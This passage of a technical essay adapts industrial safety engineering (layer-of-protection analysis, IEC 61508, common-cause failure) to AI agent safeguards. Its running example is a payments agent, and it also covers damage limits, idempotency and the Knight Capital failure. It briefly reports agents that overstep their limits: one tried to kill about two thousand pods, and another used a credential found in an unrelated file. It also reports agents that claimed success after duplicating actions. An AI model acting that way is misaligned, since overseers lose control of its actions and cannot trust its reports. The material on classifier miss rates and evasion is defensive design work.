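People also run several agents at once. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four Claude Code sessions open and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Anthropic published this customer story to promote its product, so it is no guide to how common the practice is. A limit for each session is not enough when people work this way, because four sessions that may each delete 50 files an hour may together delete 200.

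Parallel action was less of a concern within a single Copilot session. Liu and colleagues found that 93% of the agent's batches of tool calls contained only one call. The largest batch had 108, but the calls that agents ran together were mostly reads. Agents nearly always edited files and ran commands one at a time.

### Calls that act on many objects

Counting calls can be misleading. Anthropic reports that Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods during a long session, but doesn't report how many commands Claude used. Claude could have written one command that matched every pod, or a loop that sent a separate command to each. The log would then contain either one call or about two thousand for the same damage.

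The number of commands also changes how a check fails. Suppose a check misses 10% of dangerous commands. If one command covers all two thousand pods, there is a 10% chance of losing every pod and a 90% chance of losing none. If there is a separate command for each pod and the check's errors are independent, the company will almost certainly lose about 200 pods. The expected loss is 200 pods either way, but losing all two thousand at once may be much harder to recover from. The company should therefore estimate each call's blast radius separately from the number of calls.

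### Getting a rate from the logs

Many logs lack the information needed for an estimate. *SMetric* (2026), a study of scheduling agents' requests, recorded when each model request arrived, which session and earlier request it came from, and whether a person or the agent triggered it. The requests carried no session identifier, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards. Anthropic couldn't follow sequences of calls in its study of customers' agents for the same reason. A company that runs its own agent can avoid this problem by recording a session identifier from the start, along with each call's arguments, its result, the number of objects it affected and whether it was a retry.

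The yearly total should be based on the mean number of calls per session, because the median leaves out the effect of the few enormous sessions. In the TraceLab data, the median session had 25 tool calls and the mean was 101, so multiplying the number of sessions by the median would miss three-quarters of the calls. The 99th percentile was 1,438 calls, so an alarm set there would go off for about one session in a hundred. Those sessions made at least 14% of all the calls. A limit on calls per session would have to be well above the median to let ordinary long jobs finish.

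A whole-day average understates the rate in busy hours. Copilot's daytime peaks were four to five times its baseline. Its sample covered at most three time zones, all in the United States, so a company with offices around the world might have a flatter pattern. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of the daytime level. To find its own peak, a company can count the calls in each hour of the year and sort the 8,760 results. A safeguard built for exactly the 99th-percentile rate would be overloaded for up to about 88 hours a year.

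The peak rate of calls determines how much capacity a safeguard needs, because calls that arrive faster than the safeguard can check them have to wait or go through unchecked.

### Two agents with the same yearly total

The accounts-payable agent makes 2,000 payments a day, about 250 an hour over an eight-hour day, and 600 in its busiest hour of the year. A hypothetical operations agent that restarts servers also averages 2,000 calls a day, or 730,000 a year, but its peak is much higher. It answers an average of 20 alerts a day, at any hour, and restarts 100 servers for each. Four times a year, a network failure sets off 60 alerts in one hour, and the agent tries to restart 6,000 servers.

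Suppose each agent has an automatic check that takes one second per call and handles one call at a time, or 3,600 an hour. The payment agent never comes close to that limit. The operations agent averages only 83 calls an hour, about 2% of the check's capacity, but in a network failure it requests restarts faster than the check can process them. At the end of the hour, 2,400 restarts are still waiting, and the last one waits 40 minutes while the company's systems are down.

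The 99th percentile wouldn't reveal this problem, because four hours a year are too few to affect it. If the other alerts arrive at random, the 99th-percentile hour has three alerts and 300 restarts, a twentieth of the number in a network failure. Three months of logs might not help either, because if the failures are also random, there is a 37% chance that the logs contain none. The company should also ask its engineers how many alerts a major failure could set off, and test the check at that rate.

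The agents also make different kinds of errors. A wrong payment is usually a separate mistake, so the company should check each payment against the supplier's record. If the operations agent misdiagnoses 1 alert in 1,000, it does so an average of 7.3 times a year and wrongly restarts 100 servers each time, or 730 a year. Checking each restart separately would help little, because all 100 restarts in an incident are valid commands based on the same wrong diagnosis.

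A person could review the diagnosis instead, but that would mean 20 decisions on an average day and one a minute during a network failure, when the engineers are busiest. The operations agent therefore also needs a fixed rule, such as restarting five servers and continuing only if they come back healthy and the fault clears. If the rule catches every wrong diagnosis after those five restarts, the number of wrongly restarted servers falls from 730 a year to about 37. The rule also delays every correct repair, so the company has to decide how many extra minutes of downtime it can accept.

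## Setting a failure target and dividing it among the safeguards

The busiest hour determines how many calls a safeguard must handle. The share of dangerous calls it may miss depends on how often the agent proposes them and how much harm the company will accept. Engineers who design protection for chemical plants and oil platforms have a standard way to calculate this share. They developed it for valves, sensors and plant operators, so applying it to an AI agent's payments is an extrapolation and not established practice.

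### From tolerable harm to an allowed miss rate

The company first decides how often it could accept the harm. Suppose it can live with one seriously wrong payment a year, an average loss of $8,000. The agent proposes 73 dangerous payments a year, so its safeguards together may miss 1 in 73:

**allowed miss rate = tolerable harms a year ÷ dangerous calls a year = 1 ÷ 73 ≈ 1.4%**

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the same rule for industrial shutdown systems and shows how much more reliable a safeguard must be when it is needed more often. In its example, a drum collects gas from a plant in an emergency. If the pressure gets too high, an automatic valve must open, and if it doesn't, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable rate for both failing together is once in 10,000 years,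 and the paper's figures imply that the mechanical device fails 1 time in 100. The automatic valve may therefore fail in 1 of 200 emergencies if there are two a year, but in only 1 of 2,000 if there are 20 a year.

The allowed miss rate would fall to 0.7% if fraudsters doubled the number of dangerous payments, and rise to 2.7% if the company halved that number by cleaning up its supplier records. Preventing errors may well be cheaper than building a better check.

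The tolerable frequency of harm strongly affects the design. An agent that renews prescriptions might propose 73 dangerous renewals a year, but its operator might accept serious harm to a patient only once a century. The safeguards could then miss no more than 1 in 7,300 of those renewals.

The target also covers all causes together, so the company has to divide it among them. In the earlier example, 50 of the 73 dangerous payments went to suppliers with new bank details and the other 23 to established accounts. If each group may cause half a wrong payment a year, the safeguards may miss 1% of the first group and 2.2% of the second. If the company gave each group the full allowance, it would have two wrong payments a year.

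### Which safeguards count

Most plants have several safeguards against each accident. Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a simplified method for deciding whether they are enough. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, valid only if the analyst follows strict rules. The method's first textbook, published in 2001, was written principally by Bridges and Dowell.

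A safeguard has to meet three conditions to count, as AIChE's *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains:

- It must be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed. A log of payments doesn't qualify, because the money has gone by the time anyone reads it.
- It must be independent of whatever started the problem and of the other layers. If a corrupted supplier file caused the wrong payment, a comparison with that file doesn't qualify.
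- It must be auditable. The company needs records and tests that show whether it works.

The process-safety firm Primatech points out that a safeguard can qualify against one cause and not another. For example, a rule that each invoice can be paid only once prevents duplicate payments but not a first payment to a fraudster's account. The analyst therefore has to repeat the exercise for each cause.

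Bridges and colleagues don't allow an analyst to count the same work group twice in one scenario. Under that rule, two clerks on the same accounts team who both approve a payment count as one layer. This seems right for payments too, since the clerks probably have the same training and workload and are used to trusting each other.

The failure probability must cover everything that can stop the safeguard from working. A relief valve opens to release excess pressure from a vessel, but it can't do this if somebody has left a neighbouring valve shut and cut the relief valve off from the vessel. Bridges and colleagues describe studies by several companies in which relief valves failed with a probability of 0.1% to 2%, while the probability that a neighbouring valve was shut by mistake was 1% to 4%, even when a tag showed that it should stay open. A company that tests only its payment classifier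 could similarly underestimate the failure probability, because the test would leave out payments that reach the bank by another route and days when an employee has switched the classifier off.

Bridges and colleagues often see two other faults that would be just as tempting with agents. Analysts copy failure probabilities from published lists without checking them at their own site, and they "cook" the numbers by adding favourable assumptions until the result meets the target. For example, a company might assume, without any supporting records, that its bank will recover half of any misdirected money.

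### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose the company's first layer is a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous payments. This rate is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured it for its coding agent's classifier, and Bridges and colleagues warn about borrowing numbers in this way. At that rate, about 12 of 73 dangerous payments a year get through.

A second, independent check that misses 10% reduces this to about 1.2:

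**73 × 0.17 × 0.10 ≈ 1.2 wrong payments a year**

The combined miss rate is 1.7%, slightly above the allowed 1.4%. The company could meet the target by lowering the second check's miss rate to 8% or less, or by keeping that check as it is and improving the classifier until it misses less than 14%.

The company can also use this calculation to check its assumptions in operation. The second check should stop about 11 dangerous payments a year that the classifier missed. If it stops 30, the classifier is worse than the company assumed, or the agent is proposing dangerous payments more often. Bridges and colleagues treat such events as near misses and complain that plants report too few of them. They expect 20 to 100 reports for each loss, but the industry files about 2.

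Multiplying the two miss rates is only correct if 10% is the second check's miss rate *for payments that the classifier missed*. Those are probably harder to spot than the average dangerous payment. If we don't know how the two checks' errors overlap, their combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, or up to 7.3 wrong payments a year.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose that 5% of dangerous payments result from a wrong account number in the supplier database. If both checks compare payments with that database, both will miss all of these. Their overall miss rates could still be 17% and 10% (if they miss 12.6% and 5.3% of the other dangerous payments), so testing each check separately would reveal nothing unusual. But 5.6% of dangerous payments would now get past both checks, or 4.1 a year instead of 1.2.

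The bad records alone cause 3.7 of those payments, so a third check against the same database could not reduce the total to one a year. Phoning the supplier on a number from the original contract might achieve that. A number printed on the invoice is less reliable, because the fraudster may have written the invoice.

Engineers often allow for such failures with a β-factor, the share of a component's failures that they expect to also affect its duplicates. A draft of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2025) includes this method for hardware. For an agent's checks, engineers would have to estimate the equivalent share by testing how language models fail together.

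*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports such a test on models used to judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

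A correlation can be turned into a combined miss rate. If two checks miss shares *a* and *b* of dangerous payments and their misses have correlation ρ, then

**share missed by both = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))**

When ρ = 0, the formula reduces to the product of the two failure rates. If the classifier fails 17% of the time, the second check fails 10% of the time and ρ = 0.56, both fail together 8% of the time. The table compares this with other cases.

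| How the two checks' errors are related | Combined miss rate | Wrong payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| Correlation of 0.07 | 2.5% | 1.8 |
| 5% of dangerous payments defeat both checks | 5.6% | 4.1 |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 8.0% | 5.8 |
| The second check catches everything the first one misses, except the 10% that defeats both | 10% | 7.3 |

The 0.07 is the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between leading models and smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pairing leading models from different companies did not lower the correlation in the same way. It averaged 0.42 for those pairs and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same company, but also highly correlated errors among the more accurate models, regardless of who made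 them.

But the smaller models were right only 66% of the time on the same questions. If a check built on one of them missed 34% of dangerous payments, with a correlation of 0.07, about 5.1 wrong payments a year would get through, close to the 5.8 for the stronger but more similar check. These correlations are only a rough guide, because judging answers is a different task from checking payments.

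Using another type of model may not prevent correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two products of another type, called decision models, and found that their errors were correlated too, though two products are too few to generalize from. A fixed rule that uses a separate record, such as a bank's own confirmation of who owns an account, seems more likely to fail on different payments from the ones the models get wrong.

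There is some dispute about how to interpret such correlations. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for all of them. This matters less to the company, which needs to know how many dangerous payments get past both checks, because each one loses $8,000 whatever the reason they missed it.

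A system of safeguards is sometimes safer when their failures are correlated. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose three layers for AI agents and conclude that assuming independence overestimates the risk when failures are correlated. Each of their layers guards against a different danger, so one failure is enough to make the system unsafe. But when two checks cover the same payment, both have to fail before it does harm, so assuming independence underestimates the risk if their failures are correlated.

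Bridges and colleagues say that analysts can't use LOPA when the layers aren't independent and must use a fault tree or an event tree instead. With an event tree, analysts trace a dangerous payment through each check in order, using probabilities that depend on what has already happened. For the payments agent, the tree could first branch on whether the supplier record is wrong, with separate miss rates for the checks in each case.

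### Demand modes and integrity levels

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both divide safety functions into three modes:

- In low-demand mode, a dangerous situation calls for the function no more than once a year. The invented company's agent tries to delete the payment records about once a century, so a safeguard against that would be in this mode.
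- In high-demand mode, dangerous situations arise more than once a year. With 73 dangerous payments a year, the payment checks would be in this mode.
- In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. A control that constantly limits how hard a robot can push is an example.

The mode of the payment checks depends on how often the company needs them to stop a payment, not on the 730,000 payments they examine each year.

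Engineers use different measures for these modes. The average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg, is the chance that the function doesn't work when a dangerous situation arises. The average frequency of dangerous failure per hour, or PFH, is how often the function fails in a way that could cause harm. The standards divide both measures into bands called safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the strictest.

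| Safety integrity level | PFDavg (low demand) | PFH (high demand and continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The once-a-year boundary is somewhat arbitrary. Lundteigen and Rausand question it and note that PFDavg can also work for some high-demand systems. IEC 61511 allows either measure in high-demand mode but, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out, doesn't explain how to choose between them.

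The choice of measure can change the integrity level. An allowed miss rate of 1.4% falls within level 1 under PFDavg, but one wrong payment a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is eleven times the upper limit for level 1 under PFH. The company should therefore state its target as wrong payments a year and not claim an integrity level. The levels also carry other requirements, such as that a level 2 function in high-demand mode must still work after one hardware fault.

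The next edition of the standard will probably not fill the gap for AI. According to IEC's summary, the third edition of part 1 clarifies the position of AI in its scope, but limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on part 5, which gives methods for choosing integrity levels.

### When a safeguard has silently stopped working

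A 17% miss rate covers only the errors a classifier makes while it is running. A classifier can also stop working altogether. A software update might disconnect it from the payment system, or an employee might switch it off during an outage and forget to switch it back on. If payments still go through, the classifier catches none of the dangerous ones until somebody notices.

Suppose the classifier stops working λ times a year on average, and the company tests it every τ years and repairs it at once. If λτ is small, the chance that the classifier has already failed at time *t* after a test is about λ*t*. This rises steadily from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so the average is half of λτ:

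**PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫ λ*t* d*t* (from 0 to τ) = λτ/2**

With one failure every two years (λ = 0.5) and monthly tests (τ = 1/12), the classifier is not working about 2% of the time. During that time, the agent proposes about 1.5 dangerous payments a year (73 × 0.0208), which exceeds the target of one even if the classifier never makes a mistake while it is running.

We can also count the episodes in which a classifier failure leads to harm. The classifier fails only 0.5 times a year, so there can be at most 0.5 such episodes a year. Lundteigen and Rausand use this kind of limit for high-demand systems, where the frequency of hazardous events is no higher than the PFH.

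Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. In a plant, the first emergency after a safeguard fails usually reveals the failure. If the pressure rises and the valve stays shut, the vessel may burst, and the staff will know that the valve has failed, so one failure leads to one accident. An agent's wrong payment, however, may go unnoticed for weeks while the agent keeps making more of them.

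With monthly tests, a hidden failure lasts half a month on average, long enough for about three dangerous payments. At half a failure a year, that gives the 1.5 wrong payments a year. In about one episode in six, the next test comes before any dangerous payment, so the company should expect 0.42 harmful episodes a year, averaging 3.6 wrong payments each. If it discovered the first wrong payment immediately and repaired the classifier, it would lose only 0.42 payments a year, less than a third as many.

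Silent failures can also affect several layers at once. If one faulty update disconnects both the 17% check and the 10% check, the company should expect 2.7 wrong payments a year, with 1.5 occurring while the checks are disconnected and 1.2 while they are running.

Testing daily instead would reduce the 1.5 to about 0.05. Plants can't easily test more often, because testing interrupts work and wears out the equipment. In the gas-drum example, 20 emergencies a year would require 36 tests a year, and a target ten times stricter would require 359, which Lundteigen and colleagues consider unrealistic. A payment classifier is easier to test often, because sending a dummy payment through it takes seconds and causes no wear.

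The classifier's false alarms can also show, without extra testing, whether it is working. At the rate used earlier, it wrongly stops about eight of the company's 2,000 payments a day. If these false alarms are independent, the chance of a day without one is about 0.03%, so a day with no stopped payments almost certainly means the classifier isn't working.

But a test reveals only failures in the parts of the system it exercises. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, give the example of a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. The detector passes even if dirt has blocked the main opening. The method includes a separate probability for failures that no test reveals. Sending a dummy payment straight to the classifier has the same weakness, because the classifier may answer correctly even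 if the payment system no longer sends payments to it. The dummy has to follow the same route as a real payment.

### Objections to putting numbers on agent risk

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because many similar valves have worn out in similar conditions. Software instead fails because somebody designed, configured or updated it badly, which Hauge and colleagues call a systematic failure. IEC 61508 requires numbers mainly for random hardware failures and treats systematic ones qualitatively. On this view, the λ of 0.5 for the classifier is more a guess about how often the company's own staff will make such mistakes than a failure rate.

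Hauge and colleagues think engineers should estimate systematic failures anyway, because these can be the main reason a safety system doesn't work. Equipment makers who leave them out often claim failure rates at least ten times lower than operators have seen. Leaving out the agent's systematic failures would be worse, because almost all of its failures are systematic. Systematic failures can also disable several components at once, which is another reason not to simply multiply the miss rates together.

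The miss rate may also change without warning. Bensalem and colleagues say that a company must re-estimate its probabilities from new records whenever the model changes. A new kind of invoice could also change the miss rate, even if the software stays the same. Each step in a session depends on earlier ones, so a thousand calls from a few long sessions contain less information than a thousand independent calls.

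Attackers cause a deeper problem because they don't choose payments at random. If a fraudster finds wording that gets past the classifier, they can use it on every invoice, and the classifier's miss rate for those invoices is close to 100%. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that conventional probabilistic analysis is impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt. That analysis requires listing everything that could go wrong and how often, and such systems are too new and complex for that.

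Process engineers have trouble with the list too. In 2005, an overfilled petrol tank at Buncefield in England caused a series of explosions and a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks. Bridges and colleagues think most analysts would have predicted a pool of burning petrol beside the tank, because petrol was not thought to explode easily in the open. They think those analysts would have seen the safeguards that plants now consider necessary as excessive.

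Even a measured miss rate can be very uncertain. Anthropic's 17% came from only 52 dangerous actions, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. With an independent second check that misses 10%, the company could expect between 0.7 and 2.2 wrong payments a year, so it can't tell whether it meets its target. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the difference between coding and payments.

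### Methods that don't need probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier propose borrowing from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, which often manage risks without estimating their frequency. They draw on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies. Several would suit the payments agent:

- Fail-safe design makes a fault lead to a safe state. If the classifier doesn't answer, the payment waits.
- A safety margin makes the system stronger than the calculation requires. The company might aim for a combined miss rate of 0.3% when 1.4% would do.
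- Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis goes through the components one at a time, asking how each could fail and how serious the result would be. For the supplier database, one answer is that a shifted row could misdirect every payment.
- Bounding analysis looks for the largest possible harm and ignores how likely it is. If every check failed for a day, the company could lose $16 million.
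- In a checkride, an experienced examiner watches a new operator at work before letting them work alone. An accountant could do the same with a new version of the agent.

There is limited evidence that such a catalogue is useful. When Shi and Gutfraind applied it to a system that answered questions from a company's documents, they judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The team had already considered or used another 31%. The project aimed to reduce false answers and did not test the strategies against attackers.

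These methods have drawbacks as well. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safety systems add complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The company also can't tell from a list of strategies when it has done enough. Gutfraind and Bier expect organisations to rely more on probabilities as data accumulates.

### How far to trust the calculation

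Given these objections, the figure of 1.2 wrong payments a year is not reliable as a forecast. Hauge and colleagues take a similar view of such results for industrial systems, treating them as a basis for comparing designs and following trends rather than as true values.

Some conclusions hold even when the inputs are badly wrong. Suppose the company's second layer is a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous payments, the share that paid testers caught in Anthropic's study. Of the 12.4 that get past the classifier, 10.7 still go through. If the person catches three times as many, 7.3 do. Neither result is close to one a year, so the company can tell that it needs a different second layer without measuring the reviewer more precisely.

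The arithmetic can't show whether a check that misses 17% of dangerous payments, followed by one that misses 10%, is good enough. The pair could let through anywhere from 1.2 to 7.3 wrong payments a year, depending on how much their errors overlap, and a determined attacker could make the result much worse. Measuring the overlap could take years because the company would have to collect enough dangerous payments. It would do better to add a limit that still holds when both checks fail, such as a daily cap on how much money the agent can send to a new account.

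## Limiting the damage one call or a burst of calls can do

A daily cap on payments to new accounts limits the loss even if every check fails, because it does not depend on anyone recognising a payment as wrong. Once the agent has sent the permitted amount, the payment system refuses any more payments to new accounts that day, including legitimate ones. A company should therefore set its limits before it designs any checks. The payment system has to enforce the limits, since an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

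### Inherently safer design

In 1974, a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, caused one of the worst vapour-cloud explosions on record. Three years later, Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI asked in a lecture whether plants needed such large quantities of dangerous material. His approach of removing a danger instead of guarding against it became known as inherently safer design. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz gives the principle as "what you don't have, can't leak". He points out that the toxic chemical that leaked at Bhopal in India was convenient to store but not essential. Many companies drastically cut their stocks of such chemicals after that leak.

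Dennis Hendershot, writing in the engineering magazine CEP (2012), lists four strategies: substitute, minimise, moderate and simplify. For an agent, they suggest the following changes:

- Remove the capability, such as the agent's permission to delete the payment records.
- Replace the action with a reversible version, such as archiving a record instead of deleting it.
- Reduce the amount at stake. The agent could pay from an account that holds only one day's money.
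- Simplify. If every payment leaves by one route, one limit can cover them all.

Kletz calls his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Hendershot gives the example of petrol, which is useful because it burns, so no refinery can remove that hazard completely. Similarly, a payment agent must be able to move money.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A narrowly scoped credential permits only the operations that one task needs, so it blocks any other call the agent makes, whether by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in an invoice. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, tells developers to use restricted keys with only the permissions their requests need. The accounts-payable agent could have a key that reads supplier records and releases payments but can't change bank details or raise limits.

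Scoping doesn't help with a wrong payment, because a wrong payment uses the same permission as a correct one. It also covers only the credentials the company has thought about. PocketOS's agent, for example, used a token it found in an unrelated file, so the company should remove other credentials from every machine the agent can read.

### Making mistakes reversible

Soft deletion hides a record and erases it only after a set period. A delay window similarly delays other actions so that a person can cancel a call before it takes effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes an agent's reversible changes on a shadow copy and holds outward-facing actions in an outbox until it has validated them.

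A recovery window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. If staff notice 60% of wrong deletions within two days and 90% within two weeks, a two-day window leaves 40% of them permanent and a two-week window leaves 10%. The agent also must not have permission to shorten the window or empty the bin.

Backups protect against deletions that nobody notices in time, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends keeping them offsite or on write-once storage. But restoring a backup can cause new errors. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had a program edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then restored the original, which also erased the second writer's work. If the company restored Monday's supplier file to undo a wrong change on Tuesday, it would also lose Wednesday's correct changes and start paying closed accounts.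 Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it didn't resolve overlapping edits.

A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use by agents to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. A saga pairs each step of a long job with a compensating step. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that the pattern assumes a compensating step exists and that the system can reconstruct the original state. The compensating step for a misdirected bank transfer is a request for the money back, which the recipient may refuse.

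It is safer to put irreversible steps last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions until the whole job is ready to commit, so a payment, for example, is not sent if an earlier step fails. This works only for actions that somebody has correctly classified as irreversible.

### Limiting size and speed

A cap per call stops a single huge mistake, such as paying $800,000 on an invoice for $8,000, and a cap per day limits the total. Neither does much to prevent small errors, because a wrong payment of $8,000 is the same size as a correct one.

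A rate limit restricts how many calls the agent can make in a given time. Kletz describes a chemical equivalent, in which a long thin tube replaces a large reaction vessel. The width of the tube limits how fast it can leak, and an operator can stop the leak by closing a valve. The tube has to be no wider than the plant needs. In theory, 1 cm is enough for 1,000 tonnes a year and 5 cm for 20,000. The company's agent makes 600 payments in its busiest hour, so a limit of 700 an hour would rarely delay it, whereas a limit of 10,000 would give very little protection. A payment provider's rate limit isn't a substitute, because the provider presumably sets it to protect its servers.

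A circuit breaker halts the agent when something unusual happens and keeps it halted until a person restarts it. The company normally makes about 27 payments a day to new accounts, so it might set the breaker to trip at 20 in an hour. If a faulty import shifted every supplier's bank details by one row, the agent would make 20 such payments in about five minutes and trip the breaker. The breaker would not catch an error that affects only one payment a day.

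A dry run shows what a call would do without doing it. For the agent asked to clean up old branches, a dry run could have listed the shared branches it was about to delete. But a person or a program has to check the list, and the data can change before the real run. Small first batches limit the damage from errors that show up quickly, such as a restart that leaves five servers broken. They work badly for payments because a supplier may take weeks to complain that its money hasn't arrived.

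An agent can also hand the dangerous step to a fixed script. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends this for critical tasks such as deleting dormant accounts. The script takes known steps with specified credentials, records what changed and writes an "undo file" that describes how to reverse the changes. The agent can't change how the script deletes an account, but it may still choose the wrong account.

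### Paying once when the network fails

A retry after a lost or late reply can cause an agent to pay a supplier twice. The second payment is harmful even if a person properly approved the first, and a check may well miss it because the supplier, account and amount are all correct.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. An idempotency key gives a payment this property by identifying it across every attempt. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, explains how Stripe uses these keys. For an $8,000 invoice, the process could go like this:

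1. The company's payment system creates a key from the invoice number, such as "invoice-4417", and saves it.
2. It sends the payment request and the key to the payment service.
3. The service pays the supplier and saves the result under the key, but the connection drops before its reply arrives.
4. The agent sees a timeout and asks for the payment again. The payment system resends the same request with the same key.
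5. The service finds the key and returns the saved result without paying again. If the original request had never arrived, the key would be new to the service, and it would make the payment now.

Without a key, the agent could look up whether the supplier has been paid before trying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing and email. When the original request had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models almost always checked first and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. In 56% of episodes where the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the agent sent a second request, and both took effect. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of episodes.

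Waiting before the check helps only if the company knows how long a request can be delayed. In one of Li's tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. With the distribution Li used, about 13% of delayed requests would arrive more than an hour late.

Letting every action accept a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% of episodes. In all the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key when it retried, so it is better for the payment system to attach the key than for the agent to do it. These percentages come from tests with deliberate faults and don't predict how often duplicates occur in normal use. Li also found that agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so their reports are a poor way to find duplicates.

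Every retry of a payment has to use the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time period. A retry by a second agent or in the next time period would then get a new key, and the company could pay the supplier twice. A key based on the invoice number avoids this, although the company would need to add an instalment number for invoices it pays in parts.

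Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in the first version of its interface, and reusing a deleted key can create a new payment. It tells customers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a proposed internet standard, was still a draft in October 2025, so other services may behave differently. The company should therefore keep its own permanent record of paid invoices, although neither the keys nor this record will prevent a payment to the wrong account.

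### Knight Capital

The classic case of harm by volume involved an automated order router, not an AI agent. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the router cost the American broker Knight Capital over $460 million. The account here follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

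The router received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones for the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused a setting once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. It kept sending new orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15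 billion in stocks it had sold short.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when volumes were high. The technology team then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

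The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. No person could have reacted in time, but an automatic stop at that point would have prevented almost all of the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

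A simpler control, which the SEC says Knight lacked, is to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A payment system can similarly refuse to send more payments, or more money, than the day's approved invoices require.

### What brokers must check before an order goes out

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, dates from 2010 and wasn't written for AI agents either. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must do the following before an order reaches the market:

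- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders that exceed price or size limits, either singly or over a short period
- reject orders that look like duplicates
- block orders that fail regulatory requirements, and keep unauthorised people out of the trading system.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. It must review all the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. In its compliance reviews, Knight had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

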